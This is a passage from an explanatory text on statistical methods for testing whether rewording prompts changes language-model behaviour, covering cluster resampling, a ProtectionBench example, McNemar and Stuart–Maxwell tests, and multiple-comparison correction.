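where the sum runs over every pair of different scores in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If the scores in a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the extra term is about zero and the ordinary standard error is right. The formula needs a fair number of clusters, so with five wordings it is safer to use the five rates directly.

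Outputs in a paraphrase experiment belong to two kinds of cluster, because each shares its complaint with some outputs and its wording with others. The right grouping depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| This rewording raises the off-task rate | Complaints, each with all its outputs under both wordings |
| Rewording in general raises it | Wordings, and complaints as well |

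In both cases, repeated runs on the same complaint stay together. Treating them as independent makes the error look too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters. Kaplan cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

The choice of cluster matters in ProtectionBench because its 285 prompts are variations on only 34 physical situations. Jev 1.13, a model that makes structured choices, put the person or animal first in 78.6 per cent of answers to the original prompts and 73.0 per cent of answers to the paraphrases. If all 1,048 answers to each version were independent, the interval for this change of −5.6 points would run from about −9.3 to −2.0, which excludes zero and would suggest a real effect. Li, Chen and colleagues instead resampled the 34 situations and got an interval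 from −22.3 to +9.8. The intervals for the other three models also included zero.

Jev's choices could have moved by 20 points without this test detecting it, so such a result is not evidence that the wording had no effect. The paper rightly reports only that there was no reliable shift under the rewrites tested. A researcher who finds no change should always report how large a change could have gone undetected.

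Every prompt in ProtectionBench has its own paraphrase, so the peculiarities of single sentences tend to average out and the result does not depend on a handful of wordings. But nobody can then tell which feature of a paraphrase mattered. The same model also wrote all the paraphrases, so they may share a style.

A mixed-effects model can handle both groupings by giving each complaint and each wording its own adjustment to the off-task rate. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the version with one kind of cluster and notes that it applies a single pooled variance even when some clusters are much more uniform than others. That assumption fits poorly when four wordings barely change the off-task rate and one raises it sharply, so it helps to report the rate for each wording too.

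### A paired test on the task labels

For one rewording, the shop can use a simple test on the same 100 complaints, once it has paired the two labels for each one:

| Original wording | On-task after rewording | Off-task after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-task | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Off-task | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

McNemar's test ignores the 79 complaints whose status stayed the same. If the wording made no difference, the other 21 should be as likely to move in one direction as the other, like tosses of a coin. Here 20 moved off-task and 1 moved back. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about once in 48,000 tries. For larger samples, there is an approximate version,

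χ² = (20 − 1)² / (20 + 1) = 17.2

where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Random variation between runs is therefore an implausible explanation for this shift. The test assumes that the complaints are independent, so if several letters concern the same faulty delivery, the shop should resample whole deliveries instead.

McNemar's test can miss a change in which task the model performs. Suppose that under a different pair of wordings the labels are:

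| First wording | Summary | Reply | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 76 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Reply | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Total under second wording | 80 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

The on-task rate is 80 per cent both times, with four complaints moving each way, so McNemar's statistic is zero. Yet replies have risen from 4 to 16, mostly on complaints where the model used to attempt no task. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends the method to several labels by comparing each label's two totals. With three labels,

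χ² = (m₂₃d₁² + m₁₃d₂² + m₁₂d₃²) / 2(m₁₂m₂₃ + m₁₂m₁₃ + m₁₃m₂₃)

where *d* is the difference between a label's two totals and *m* is the average of the two cells that connect a pair of labels. Here *d* is 0, −12 and 12, and *m* is 2 for summary and reply, 2 for summary and none, and 5 for reply and none. The statistic is 576/48, or 12, which would occur by chance about once in 400 tries.

Both tests detect only net movement. If 12 complaints went from summary to reply and 12 others went from reply to summary, neither test would detect a shift, although the rewording might well have caused all 24 changes. In that case, it is better to compare the 24 changes with the number that occur between repeated runs of the same prompt.

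If the shop tests ten rewordings separately and none has any effect, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes the 5 per cent threshold. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest probability and a looser one to each larger probability in turn. The correction has to cover every rewording the shop tried, including those it doesn't plan to report.
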